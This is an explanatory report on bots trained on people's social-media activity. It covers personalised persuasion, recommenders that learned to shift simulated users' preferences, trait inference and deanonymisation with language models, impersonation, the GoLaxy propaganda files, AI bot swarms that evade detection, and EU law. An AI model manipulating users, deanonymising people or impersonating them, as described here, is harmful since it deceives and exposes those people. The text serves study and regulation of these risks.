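The difference between the correctly tailored and untailored messages wasn't statistically significant overall, but on sanctions against China and support for NATO, the untailored message was significantly more persuasive. Tailoring to nine characteristics worked no better than tailoring to one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, since knowing that someone is a 60-year-old Democrat reveals only what such people tend to think.

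An activity log contains more specific information, such as Mara's complaints about the bus and the reporter she trusts, which could help a model avoid stereotypes. But in the study by Schwager and colleagues, information about the individual accounted for only about 10% of the improvement in imitating users' replies, so the benefit may be modest. Tailoring a message with Mara's log is also a different task from predicting her next reply, so a model that predicts her replies well may not tailor messages well.

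Results from other experiments on personalisation also conflict. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The result for interactive messages conflicts with the much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, so the smaller study may have missed a real effect.

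*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than human debaters when it had basic personal information about its opponent, but not without it. This suggests that personalisation helped, but a significant result in one condition and a non-significant one in the other don't by themselves show that the two conditions differ.

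Matching messages to people's personalities may work better than matching them to demographics. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) warn of a "manipulation machine" that infers people's personalities from the text they consume and writes matching advertisements without human help. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings about personality-tailored political advertisements in three studies. The tailored advertisements remained more persuasive than untailored ones even when people saw the warning.

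The conflicting results don't show that personalisation never works. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts reject that reading of their own study and expect future experiments to find some benefit. Even a gain of 0.43 points could matter to a campaign that reaches millions, although an average shift on an opinion scale doesn't translate directly into votes.

Most of these experiments compare different messages for the same kind of participant. Targeting can also mean choosing who sees a message. A campaign could write one strong message and use bots to find the people most likely to share it, which might be more valuable than writing a separate message for each person. TriSim's ranking of likely participants, described earlier, is closer to this use, but it predicts who will engage rather than whose mind will change.

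### Engagement, persuasion and harm

A bot trained on an activity log learns to predict engagement, while a manipulator may care about beliefs or behaviour outside the platform. Some invented posts in Mara's town show how far these can diverge:

| Post | Engagement | Effect on beliefs | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| a joke about buses | high | none | none |
| a wild rumour about the mayor that people repost to mock | high | very little | probably small |
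| the council's flood warning | moderate | many people learn of the danger | none, and it may save lives |
| a false notice that polling stations close early | low | 200 people believe it | some of them don't vote |

A search for the most engaging post would return the joke or the rumour and miss the most harmful post. A search for the most persuasive post might return the flood warning. Likes and changed opinions are not enough to show manipulation. Researchers also need to know whether the message was deceptive or exploited a weakness, and what people did as a result.

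The gap between engagement and persuasion also reduces the benefit of choosing among many drafts. Suppose a bot's predictions correlate at 0.5 with real engagement, and engagement correlates at 0.2 with persuasion. If the bot's errors are otherwise unrelated to persuasion, its predictions correlate at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 with persuasion. The draft the bot ranks highest out of 100 would then be about 1.25 standard deviations more engaging than average but only 0.25 standard deviations more persuasive. If outrage makes people share a message but also distrust it, the correlation between engagement and persuasion could be negative, and the draft chosen for engagement would be less persuasive than average.

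Experiments that change what people see have found a similar gap. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four YouTube-style experiments with 8,883 people and videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, the slanted recommender took three of its four suggestions from the same political side as the last video, and the balanced one took two.

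The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos among those watched by 6 percentage points for liberals and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. Viewing time also changed in some groups of moderates, rising by 7.3 minutes in one and falling by 4.9 minutes in another, compared with an overall average of 23 minutes.

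The slanted recommendations hardly changed attitudes. The only detectable effects on policy views were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), both in the same minimum-wage experiment. The studies were large enough to reliably detect average effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, so a large short-term effect on these issues is unlikely. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos, and sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than those that didn't.

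These experiments don't rule out effects from months of exposure or on a small vulnerable group. They also slanted the recommendations by political side and didn't search for the most persuasive videos. But they show that a change in what people watch can't be taken as evidence of a similar change in their opinions.

A system that optimises long-term engagement might be rewarded for changing what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this with simulated users whose preferences changed in response to recommendations. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences were more predictable and therefore easier to engage. A recommender trained for long-term engagement learned to move users towards those preferences.

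Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender that optimised long-term engagement with one that optimised only immediate engagement and one that was penalised for changing users' preferences too much. They scored the content users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' current ones, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

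| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, because users came to like what it showed them, but it was the worst by the other two measures. The penalty greatly reduced the shift in preferences but also lowered engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the experiment shows that the incentive can exist, not that any real platform acts on it. A change in preferences also isn't always bad. Someone may be glad to have discovered jazz through a recommendation.

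The same kind of user model can also help detect manipulation before a platform launches a new recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained one only on the options users had seen and the choices they had made, data that a real platform would have. They then used the model to train new recommenders and estimate their effects in advance. It correctly ranked the recommender with the penalty above the one without. But when the recommenders were scored by the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations, the model's estimate for the one without the penalty was 1.48, while the true score was −1.83. A platform that relied on these estimates would have chosen the better recommender but seriously underestimated the harm done by the other.

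## Can a bot expose or impersonate the person it was modelled on?

A behavioural bot can expose a person even if it is not very good at predicting their next action. Likes and ordinary posts often reveal someone's politics, and language models can sometimes identify the author of a pseudonymous account. There is less evidence about impersonation. Language models can copy a person's style well enough to fool many strangers, but none of the cases below involves a bot that learned from someone's activity log and then passed as that person on a live platform.

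### Traits people never stated

A model can estimate how Mara votes, how old she is and what she earns even if her log records none of these, because people who behave alike online often have other things in common. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) showed this with Facebook likes.

Kosinski and colleagues started with a table that had a row for each user and a column for each thing users could like. They compressed the columns into a smaller number of patterns, then used regression to relate those patterns to the users' known traits. Given only a person's likes, the model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases, gay from straight men in 88%, and African Americans from white Americans in 95%.

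These percentages come from comparing pairs of people, one from each group, so they don't mean the model is right about 88% of the men it labels as gay. If 50 of 1,000 men are gay and a model with about this ability flags 80% of them along with 20% of the straight men, only 40 of its 230 flags (17%) will be correct. A wrong label can still harm someone if an employer or a hostile government acts on it.

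Likes reveal much less about personality. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 from the 2013 study, and a correlation of 0.4 explains only 16% of the variation between people. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a later meta-analysis that found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for digital traces in general.

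Language models have made trait inference easier because they don't need separate training data for each trait. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify people as Republicans or Democrats from their online posts. Given only a Reddit user's comments in one non-political community, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.606, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Combining its predictions across all of a user's non-political communities raised the score to 0.799.

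The improvement comes from combining weak clues. If 21 texts each pointed to the right party 61% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 85% of the time. The errors in one person's texts aren't independent, so the real gain is smaller. Lee and colleagues usually got the best results by counting only the texts GPT-4o was most confident about. Posts about religion or economics revealed more than posts about sport or music, and cultural references such as Taylor Swift and Tesla also helped.

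The Reddit score probably overstates how well this would work on the general public. Lee and colleagues chose people whose comments were popular in r/Conservative or r/democrats, who are likely to be committed partisans. On Debate.org, where users had stated their party, the score for non-political posts was 0.685. Neither test included independents. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

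Posts that seem harmless individually can reveal other traits when combined. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer traits such as age, income and occupation and cite the posts behind each inference. Removing the cited posts reduced the model's success much more than removing the same number at random, so a user might protect a trait by hiding a few posts, but finding the right ones is difficult without a similar tool. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) considers an outsider who can also read text in photos and search maps, and who could use these abilities to work out an address from a picture of a flooded street.

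Even a short record of someone's social media activity may be enough to infer some of their traits. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson recruited more than 250 people for a study that took 18 minutes on average, including time on a simulated social network. With the participants' permission, a language model then inferred their traits from their activity there. Its accuracy was high, even though many participants considered themselves protective of their data, and it was higher for people who had interacted more. However, the participants judged the accuracy themselves, and people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves.

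A bot built for prediction may already contain such guesses. Zhang and colleagues' bot, for example, receives a profile of 41 inferred traits for each user. Anyone who obtained Mara's profile could read the guesses directly, including the wrong ones.

### How much friends' posts give away

Someone with access to a bot doesn't necessarily need the profile or log behind it to learn about the person it was modelled on. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) points out that anyone can query a model of a person's writing to see which statements that person is likely to make. An employer could compare the probabilities that Mara's bot gives to "I love my job" and "I'm looking for a new job". Part of the difference would come from Mara's posts and part from patterns the language model learned about people like her, and the employer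 couldn't easily separate the two.

Bagrow and colleagues wanted to know how predictable a person's writing could be, and how much of that predictability would remain without the person's own posts. They collected about 30.9 million tweets from 927 people and the 15 accounts each person mentioned most. They estimated an upper limit on how accurately any model could predict a person's writing, rather than testing a particular model.

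The estimate starts with entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next word in bits. An entropy of h bits is equivalent to choosing among 2ʰ equally likely words. At each position i in a person's tweets, Bagrow and colleagues found Λᵢ, the length of the shortest run of words starting there that hadn't appeared earlier. For a text of N words,

h = N log₂ N / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ_N)

In the eight words "the bus is late the bus is full", the first four are all new, so each has Λ = 1. At the second "the", "the bus is" has appeared before but "the bus is full" hasn't, so Λ = 4. The last three words have Λ values of 3, 2 and 1. The eight values sum to 14, which gives h = (8 × 3)/14 = 1.71 bits, or a choice among about 3.3 words. Eight different words would give 3 bits, or a choice among eight. Eight words are far too few for a real estimate, which stabilises only after about 1,000 tweets.

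A typical person in the study had an entropy of about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among 97 words from an average vocabulary of about 5,000. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, converts this into Π, the highest accuracy any model could achieve at predicting the next word:

h = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(V − 1)

V is the vocabulary size. The first two terms represent uncertainty about whether the prediction is right, and the third represents uncertainty about the correct word when the prediction is wrong. With h = 6.6 and V = 5,000, Π is about 54%, close to the study's average of 53%.

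Bagrow and colleagues measured how much a person's contacts reveal about them by looking for each run of the person's words in the contacts' earlier tweets instead of the person's own. With several contacts, they took the longest match from any of them. Eight or nine contacts provided about as much predictive information as the person's own past tweets. They then extrapolated beyond 15 contacts to estimate where the predictive information would level off.

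| Tweets available | Highest possible accuracy for the next word |
|---|---|
| the person's own | 53% |
| unrelated people's (extrapolated) | 51.2% |
| contacts' only (extrapolated) | 60.8% |
| contacts' and the person's own (extrapolated) | 64.0% |

Contacts' tweets alone therefore allow 60.8% accuracy, about 95% of the 64.0% possible with all the data. But most of that accuracy comes from ordinary English and events everyone is discussing, since even strangers' tweets allow 51.2%. Above that baseline, contacts still supply 9.6 of the 12.8 available percentage points, or 75%.

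The study doesn't show that a real model can reach these limits, or that friends' posts predict likes and votes as well as they predict words. Bagrow and colleagues identified each person's contacts from that person's own tweets, so for someone who had never joined, a platform would need another source, such as the contact lists that friends upload. Information from friends can also go out of date, and friends may write differently once the person has left.

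Refusing to share data therefore gives only partial protection. If Mara deletes her account, her friends may still complain online about Route 9, discuss local politics and congratulate her on a new job. She can't withdraw their posts, and a model can use them to make guesses about her, although they won't reveal when she would have blocked a stranger.

### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Replacing Mara's name with a random number won't hide her if her posts mention her town, job and bus route. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from clues like these. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web access correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named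 the wrong person for 25. It usually gave no answer for the others.

The researchers also had the agent try to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. They believe it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, but they couldn't fully verify the matches. In a larger test, they matched Hacker News accounts to a pool of LinkedIn profiles. With 99% of its answers correct, their method found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues but might need hours for each person, and pseudonymous users have long relied on the time this takes for protection.

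Lermen and colleagues expect a lower success rate on typical pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same, in which case a larger share of the names would be wrong. The agent misidentified 7.4% of the Hacker News users (25/338). If it correctly identified only 10% of a more careful group and misidentified another 7.4%, about four in ten of the names it gave would be wrong.

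Behavioural bots often learn from the text of posts. A training dataset that preserves this text can expose the people who wrote it, even without their usernames.

### Copying a real person

Someone setting up an ordinary fake account can copy Mara's name and photograph in minutes, but still has to write like her. A bot trained on her log could write about her usual subjects in her wording, post at her usual hours, and like her friends' posts between messages. One operator could impersonate thousands of people this way for months.

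Whether the bot could pass as Mara would depend on how well the other person knew her. Her sister might ask about last Sunday's lunch, which isn't in the public log. The bot would probably have a better chance of fooling the local reporter, who knows Mara only from her replies.

A platform could build a better copy, because it may also hold a user's private messages. On 30 December 2025, Meta received a US patent for simulating a user with a language model. According to the security company Malwarebytes, the system would train on the user's posts, comments, chats, voice messages and likes. The bot could respond to posts and private messages, and take part in simulated audio or video calls. The patent covers users who take a long break from the platform or have died.

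In Munis (2026), *Want to live forever?*, a Meta spokesperson says, "We have no plans to move forward with this example," though the company will keep exploring other uses of language models. A patent doesn't show that a company has built the system or that it works. Microsoft filed a similar patent in 2017 for a chatbot based on a person's messages, posts and other data, and later said it had no plans to develop the chatbot.

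The patent still gives a reason a platform might want such a bot. Munis reports that it describes an inactive account as harming other users' experience, more severely and permanently when the user is dead. The law firm Reed Smith quotes the patent's suggestion that others can "continue to experience the presence of the target user".

If Mara agreed to such a bot and the platform labelled it clearly, her friends could choose whether to talk to it. Without a label, they might think they were talking to her. Her consent wouldn't cover her friends, whose messages are in her private chats too.

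### Invented people aimed at real targets

A propagandist might find a copy of Mara less useful than an invented person she would trust, such as another commuter who is angry about Route 9. Her log would then help the propagandist choose what to say to her.

The leaked GoLaxy documents describe a system of this second kind. GoLaxy is a Beijing company founded by a research institute of the state-controlled Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* says Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of the company's files in April 2025. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that an employee unhappy with wages and working conditions appears to have leaked them.

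According to the documents, GoLaxy had profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents also describe work on about 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong. In *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025), Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson go further, writing that GoLaxy builds psychological profiles from social media, tailors content to a person's beliefs and vulnerabilities, and can have artificial personas hold conversations that adapt to the target. They call this kind of propaganda "operational".

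GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and denied working on campaigns in Hong Kong or Taiwan. It told the Times that its products mainly used open-source data and that it hadn't specially collected data on US officials. While the Times was seeking comment, the company removed references to its government work from its website. The removal suggests it wanted less attention on those ties, but doesn't show how well its technology works.

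Much of what the documents describe remains unproven. Goldstein and Benson acknowledge in their essay that the documents contain no examples of the tailored conversations. The Times found that they don't show how detailed the profiles of American politicians were, whether the system generated and distributed propaganda automatically in Taiwan, or how effective the campaigns were. Former US officials told the newspaper that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they can't show what the company has done with more recent language models.

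In August 2025, Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that it couldn't verify the GoLaxy documents, which weren't yet public. Goldstein and Benson have since released them in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so others can check what they contain. Even if the documents are authentic, they could exaggerate what the product does. Ohlberg (2026) reports in *Outsourcing Influence* that the fake accounts identified in the documents were at an early stage and didn't yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems still appeared to be mostly in testing, and most systems in China's opinion-management industry relied on human operators.

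The documents are therefore better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to offer than of what it could do. The published accounts also don't show that it trained bots to predict individual users' next actions. It could profile someone and write them tailored messages without such bots.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes a more autonomous threat. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion seem popular without any single account persuading anyone. It could also test many messages on real users and spread the ones that worked.

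A swarm of bots could be harder to detect if each bot were trained on a different person's activity log. Older detectors often look for accounts that post at the same times or use the same words. Bots trained this way might show fewer of these similarities, although their shared goal could still reveal them.

Many of the harms Schroeder and colleagues discuss are projections, which they distinguish from documented trends. They acknowledge that Russia's human-run Twitter operation in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content. AI could make such operations cheaper and faster, but sending more messages won't necessarily reach or persuade more people.

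### Can detectors find the bots?

*BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on bots that could write and react more like people. Its dataset, BotSim-24, combines 1,907 real Reddit accounts with 1,000 simulated accounts run by GPT-4o-mini. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about international news in six simulated Reddit communities. The researchers gave them realistic posting statistics and let GPT-4o-mini decide what to write and whom to answer.

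The table compares some of the detectors' accuracy on BotSim-24 with their accuracy on older collections of Twitter accounts.

| What the detector mainly uses | Cresci-15 | Twibot-20 | Twibot-22 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| account statistics (AdaBoost) | 95.9% | 85.7% | 69.3% | 77.5% |
| text of posts | 96.2% | 71.3% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| text and account statistics | 95.1% | 85.1% | 72.6% | 67.6% |
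| connections between accounts (BotRGCN) | 98.5% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 89.9% |

Labelling every account in BotSim-24 as human would be right 66% of the time. The text detector was less accurate than that, and the one that combined text with account statistics was barely more accurate. But the best detector, which analyses connections between accounts, was more accurate on BotSim-24 than on either Twibot collection. These results suggest that bots run by language models can still be detected, but that text has become a poor clue and detectors need to examine whom an account interacts with.

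Even the 89.9% might not carry over to a live platform. The detectors could learn from labelled examples of the same bots, which a platform facing a new campaign wouldn't have. Qiao and colleagues also collected the human activity before adding the bots, so the real users couldn't reply to them, which may have left an unnatural pattern in the connections.

A real botnet from 2023 shows a similar contrast between text and behaviour. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, from the Observatory on Social Media, describes more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. Text classifiers couldn't distinguish them from human accounts, but their coordinated behaviour revealed that they were bots.

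Neither case tested copies of real people. The BotSim-24 bots had invented profiles, and a single account impersonating Mara would not be coordinating with other accounts, so a platform could not detect it that way. The platform might instead notice that two accounts claim to be Mara, or that someone is using her account from an unfamiliar device. Stricter detection could also lead a platform to wrongly label real users as bots.

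### Public posts and consent

Most people in a public activity log never agreed to become training data for a bot. Consent became a public dispute in late 2024, when Daniel van Strien, who worked at the AI platform Hugging Face, released a dataset of one million Bluesky posts. The dataset included the time and author of each post, according to 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*. Hundreds of people replied, many of them angry that he had collected their posts without permission.

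Van Strien removed the dataset within hours. He said he had wanted to help people build tools for Bluesky, but acknowledged that his approach "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". Other people then released larger datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, some partly to provoke the people who had complained. The person behind the largest one told users not to post at all if they didn't want anyone to record their posts. So withdrawing the first dataset didn't protect the people in it, and the dispute may have encouraged others to copy more of their posts.

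Critics objected that people who post publicly don't necessarily expect a permanent copy that anyone can use to train a model. If a user deletes an embarrassing reply, it may remain in a dataset they don't know exists. Some users pointed out that Bluesky's developer guidelines require services to offer a way to delete content when a user asks. The objection is stronger when models can infer personal traits, because someone can agree to make each post public without realising what a model could infer from all of them together.

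Researchers also have good reasons to use public posts. Platforms hold far more detailed records, so a ban on public datasets would leave almost no one but the companies able to study their users' behaviour. Asking millions of people for permission is rarely practical, and a study of how misinformation spreads could miss important accounts if their owners could decline. Because Bluesky's stream is public, a propagandist can collect the same posts without a researcher's dataset.

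These arguments are stronger for some uses than for others. A bot that imitates Mara could harm her directly, whereas counting how often a rumour appears in millions of posts reveals little about her. How researchers handle the data also matters. 404 Media contrasts van Strien's release with an anonymised research dataset of 235 million Bluesky posts that came with clear opt-out instructions. That dataset is apparently Failla and Rossetti's. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' persona clusters are another compromise.

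An opt-out only works for people who know about the dataset, and it can't recall copies already downloaded. It also doesn't remove posts in which Mara's friends mention her.

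## Which laws and technical safeguards apply?

In the European Union, a campaign needs a legal basis to train bots on people's posts, and explicit consent to use people's personal data to target them with political advertisements online. Between those two steps, it can privately test hundreds of messages on the bots, and few rules apply to that testing. Technical safeguards help mostly at the training step, by making it harder to identify or copy a particular person from a dataset.

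### Collecting posts and training on them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including by predicting their interests or behaviour. A bot built to predict what Mara will do next fits this definition closely. Her posts are personal data even though they are public, so the developer needs a legal basis for using them.

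Consent is one possible legal basis, but hardly anyone in a public activity log has given it. Another is "legitimate interest", which requires the developer to weigh its reasons for using the data against the interests of the people concerned. Mara can then object, and the developer must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, it must always stop. But Mara can't object to a bot she doesn't know about. Developers normally have to inform people whose data they got elsewhere, except when this would take disproportionate effort, and a researcher with data on hundreds of thousands of users could plausibly rely on that exception.

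Data about political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation has stronger protection. A developer generally needs explicit consent to process it, or an exception such as the one for information that people have clearly made public themselves. That exception fits Mara's posts about bus spending better than a model's guess about how she votes, which she never published. Researchers have more freedom to reuse data collected for another purpose if they use safeguards such as replacing names with pseudonyms.

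Persona clusters may change the legal position. In a chapter on policing, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that analysing groups without processing personal data isn't profiling, but applying a group's profile to an individual is. By the same reasoning, assigning Mara to a cluster would profile her, but a bot that imitates a typical member of the cluster might not, even though the developer would still have used her posts to build the bot.

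The EU may soon loosen its rules on training AI with personal data. Member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new GDPR article would expressly allow developers to process personal data without consent to build and run AI, on the basis of legitimate interest. Many companies already rely on that basis, but its legality is disputed. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI".

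None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the member states will follow. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. A narrower definition might have exempted some pseudonymised activity logs from the GDPR entirely.

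Platforms also restrict training on their data. In June 2025, X changed its developer agreement to forbid using its posts to train or fine-tune foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many bots run. X's terms of service still allow the company itself to train on users' posts. Reddit also requires permission for training on its data. Such terms are contracts, so they mainly restrain researchers and companies with something to lose. They are also hard to enforce against people who copy public pages. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts whose copyright belongs to its users.

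The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives some researchers a better route to data. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request non-public data from very large platforms, including what individual users saw and how they reacted. Most behavioural bots lack these exposure records. But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, and the researchers must be independent of commercial interests. The procedure covers only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which excludes Bluesky. Platforms also don't always cooperate. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

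### What BluePrint's safeguards prevent and cost

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the Bluesky users in BluePrint didn't explicitly consent to research, and they protect them with several technical measures. Each measure also removes information that a bot could have learned from.

Because the bot is trained on clusters instead of individuals, an employer can't simply ask it what Mara thinks, and it can't learn the habits that set her apart from the rest of her cluster. How much this protects her depends on the size of the clusters, which average about 9,450 people in the 25-cluster version but only 236 in the 1,000-cluster version. Clustering also only limits what the trained bot reveals, and the dataset still contains posts by individual people.

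The researchers use an automatic tool to replace email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and web links with placeholders, and they replace usernames with a generic label. This makes it harder to look someone up or contact them, but it also means a bot can't distinguish a link to a newspaper from a link to a conspiracy site, or a mention of a minister from a mention of a friend. However, the researchers' list of removed items doesn't include the names of people or places, and a sample record on the dataset's page still names the businessman Mark Cuban.

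BluePrint also replaces clock times with each message's position in its cluster's order, because someone could match an exact time to Bluesky's public stream and find the account. As a result, a bot can't learn that Mara likes posts at breakfast or usually replies within minutes. Timing helped White and Shimorina's bot predict rare actions, although some of that information wouldn't be available in a real forecast.

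The order of messages can still reveal approximate times. An average cluster in the 25-cluster version has about 62,000 original posts from March 2025, or 1.4 per minute. Someone who finds two posts listed close together can look up their times on Bluesky and infer that anything listed between them happened at about the same time.

Each user also gets a new pseudonym in every thread. A one-way function calculates it from the account's identifier, the thread's content and a secret key, so Mara has the same pseudonym throughout one thread and a different one in the next. Someone who recognises her in a thread about buses can't use the pseudonym to find her posts in other threads. This measure probably harms prediction the most. Developers can't give a bot a person's history, as Zhang and colleagues do, or make sure that nobody appears in both the training and the test data.

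The secret key lets the researchers delete a user's records from the public dataset on request. The user submits their account identifier, and the researchers recalculate the pseudonyms to find the records. Removal should have little effect on accuracy unless many people from one group leave. Copies that others have already downloaded would remain, however. Anyone who obtained the key could also repeat the calculation for every known Bluesky account and link the pseudonyms to real users.

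Releasing the data without the trained bots keeps manipulators from getting a ready-made imitation, but it also makes the published scores harder for other researchers to check. A determined person could still fine-tune a similar 7-billion-parameter model on the released data. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues planned to allow only research use, but the dataset's page lists the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The page does require people to share their contact details.

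None of these measures hides the wording of the posts. The sample record contains a complete post, and searching for a distinctive sentence from it may reveal the author, even without the re-identification methods described earlier. Rewording every post would make this harder, but would also remove the style the bots are supposed to learn. If people can still find out who wrote the posts, the records are probably still personal data and subject to the GDPR.

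### Limits on advertising and manipulation

Under the DSA, platforms may not choose advertisements by profiling users with sensitive data, such as political opinions, or by profiling users they know to be minors at all. These limits apply only to paid advertisements. A separate DSA rule, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, bans platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It does not cover what a campaign writes in a post.

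The European Union's regulation on political advertising is stricter. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label that identifies the sponsor, with information on the cost and any targeting. To target people online using personal data, an advertiser must have collected the data from those people and obtained their explicit consent specifically for political advertising. It may not profile them using sensitive data. A campaign that had copied Mara's posts from Bluesky would probably not count as having collected the data from her, and it would certainly lack her explicit consent.

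Meta and Google responded by leaving the EU's political advertising market. The news site Pulse-Z reports that this removed about €87 million in annual spending, and that much of the activity moved to unpaid posts and work with influencers. The regulation may have encouraged campaigns to use unpaid posts, to which fewer of its rules apply.

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

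- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to substantially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the guidelines, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training because they improved its performance, even if nobody intended the manipulation. Williams and Carroll's experiment, in which models learned to manipulate vulnerable simulated users, shows how this could happen. The ban can also apply before any harm has occurred, as long as harm is reasonably likely.

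The requirement of significant harm is difficult to apply to politics. The guidelines mainly discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, although broader harm to society can add to these. If a chatbot tells people that polling stations close early and 200 of them don't vote, it has deceived them and changed their behaviour, but a lost vote doesn't clearly fit any of the main categories. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that political profiling could significantly affect people without causing significant harm in the AI Act's sense.

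A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, but nothing on simulated audiences.

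The AI Act also classifies systems intended to influence elections or people's votes as "high-risk". Providers can still sell these systems but must assess and manage their risks. The category excludes systems whose output people don't encounter directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. The obligations won't apply until December 2027, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), and the final guidelines on what counts as high-risk are due by the end of 2026.

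### A campaign that tests its messages in private

Suppose Mara's town is in the EU and is holding a referendum on scrapping Route 9. A campaign copies the public posts of 5,000 residents, trains a bot on each resident's posts and tests 200 drafts on the bots. The winning draft says the route costs every household €400 a year, when the true figure is €40. Staff publish it on the campaign's own account without paying to promote it or choosing who sees it.

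| What the campaign does | Rules that apply | Rules that probably don't apply |
|---|---|---|
| trains bots on residents' posts | GDPR | consent rule for targeted political advertisements |
| tests 200 drafts in private | GDPR, because the bots profile residents | AI Act's high-risk category |
| publishes the winner unpaid and untargeted | political advertising regulation, but few of its duties | DSA's advertising limits, consent rule for targeting |
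| misleads voters about the cost | possibly the AI Act's ban on manipulation | |

The GDPR is the main obstacle, because the campaign would need a legal basis for profiling residents and probably explicit consent to infer their political opinions. But residents are unlikely to discover the bots, and a regulator is unlikely to investigate without a complaint. If the campaign used bots built from truly anonymous group data, the GDPR might not apply to the testing.

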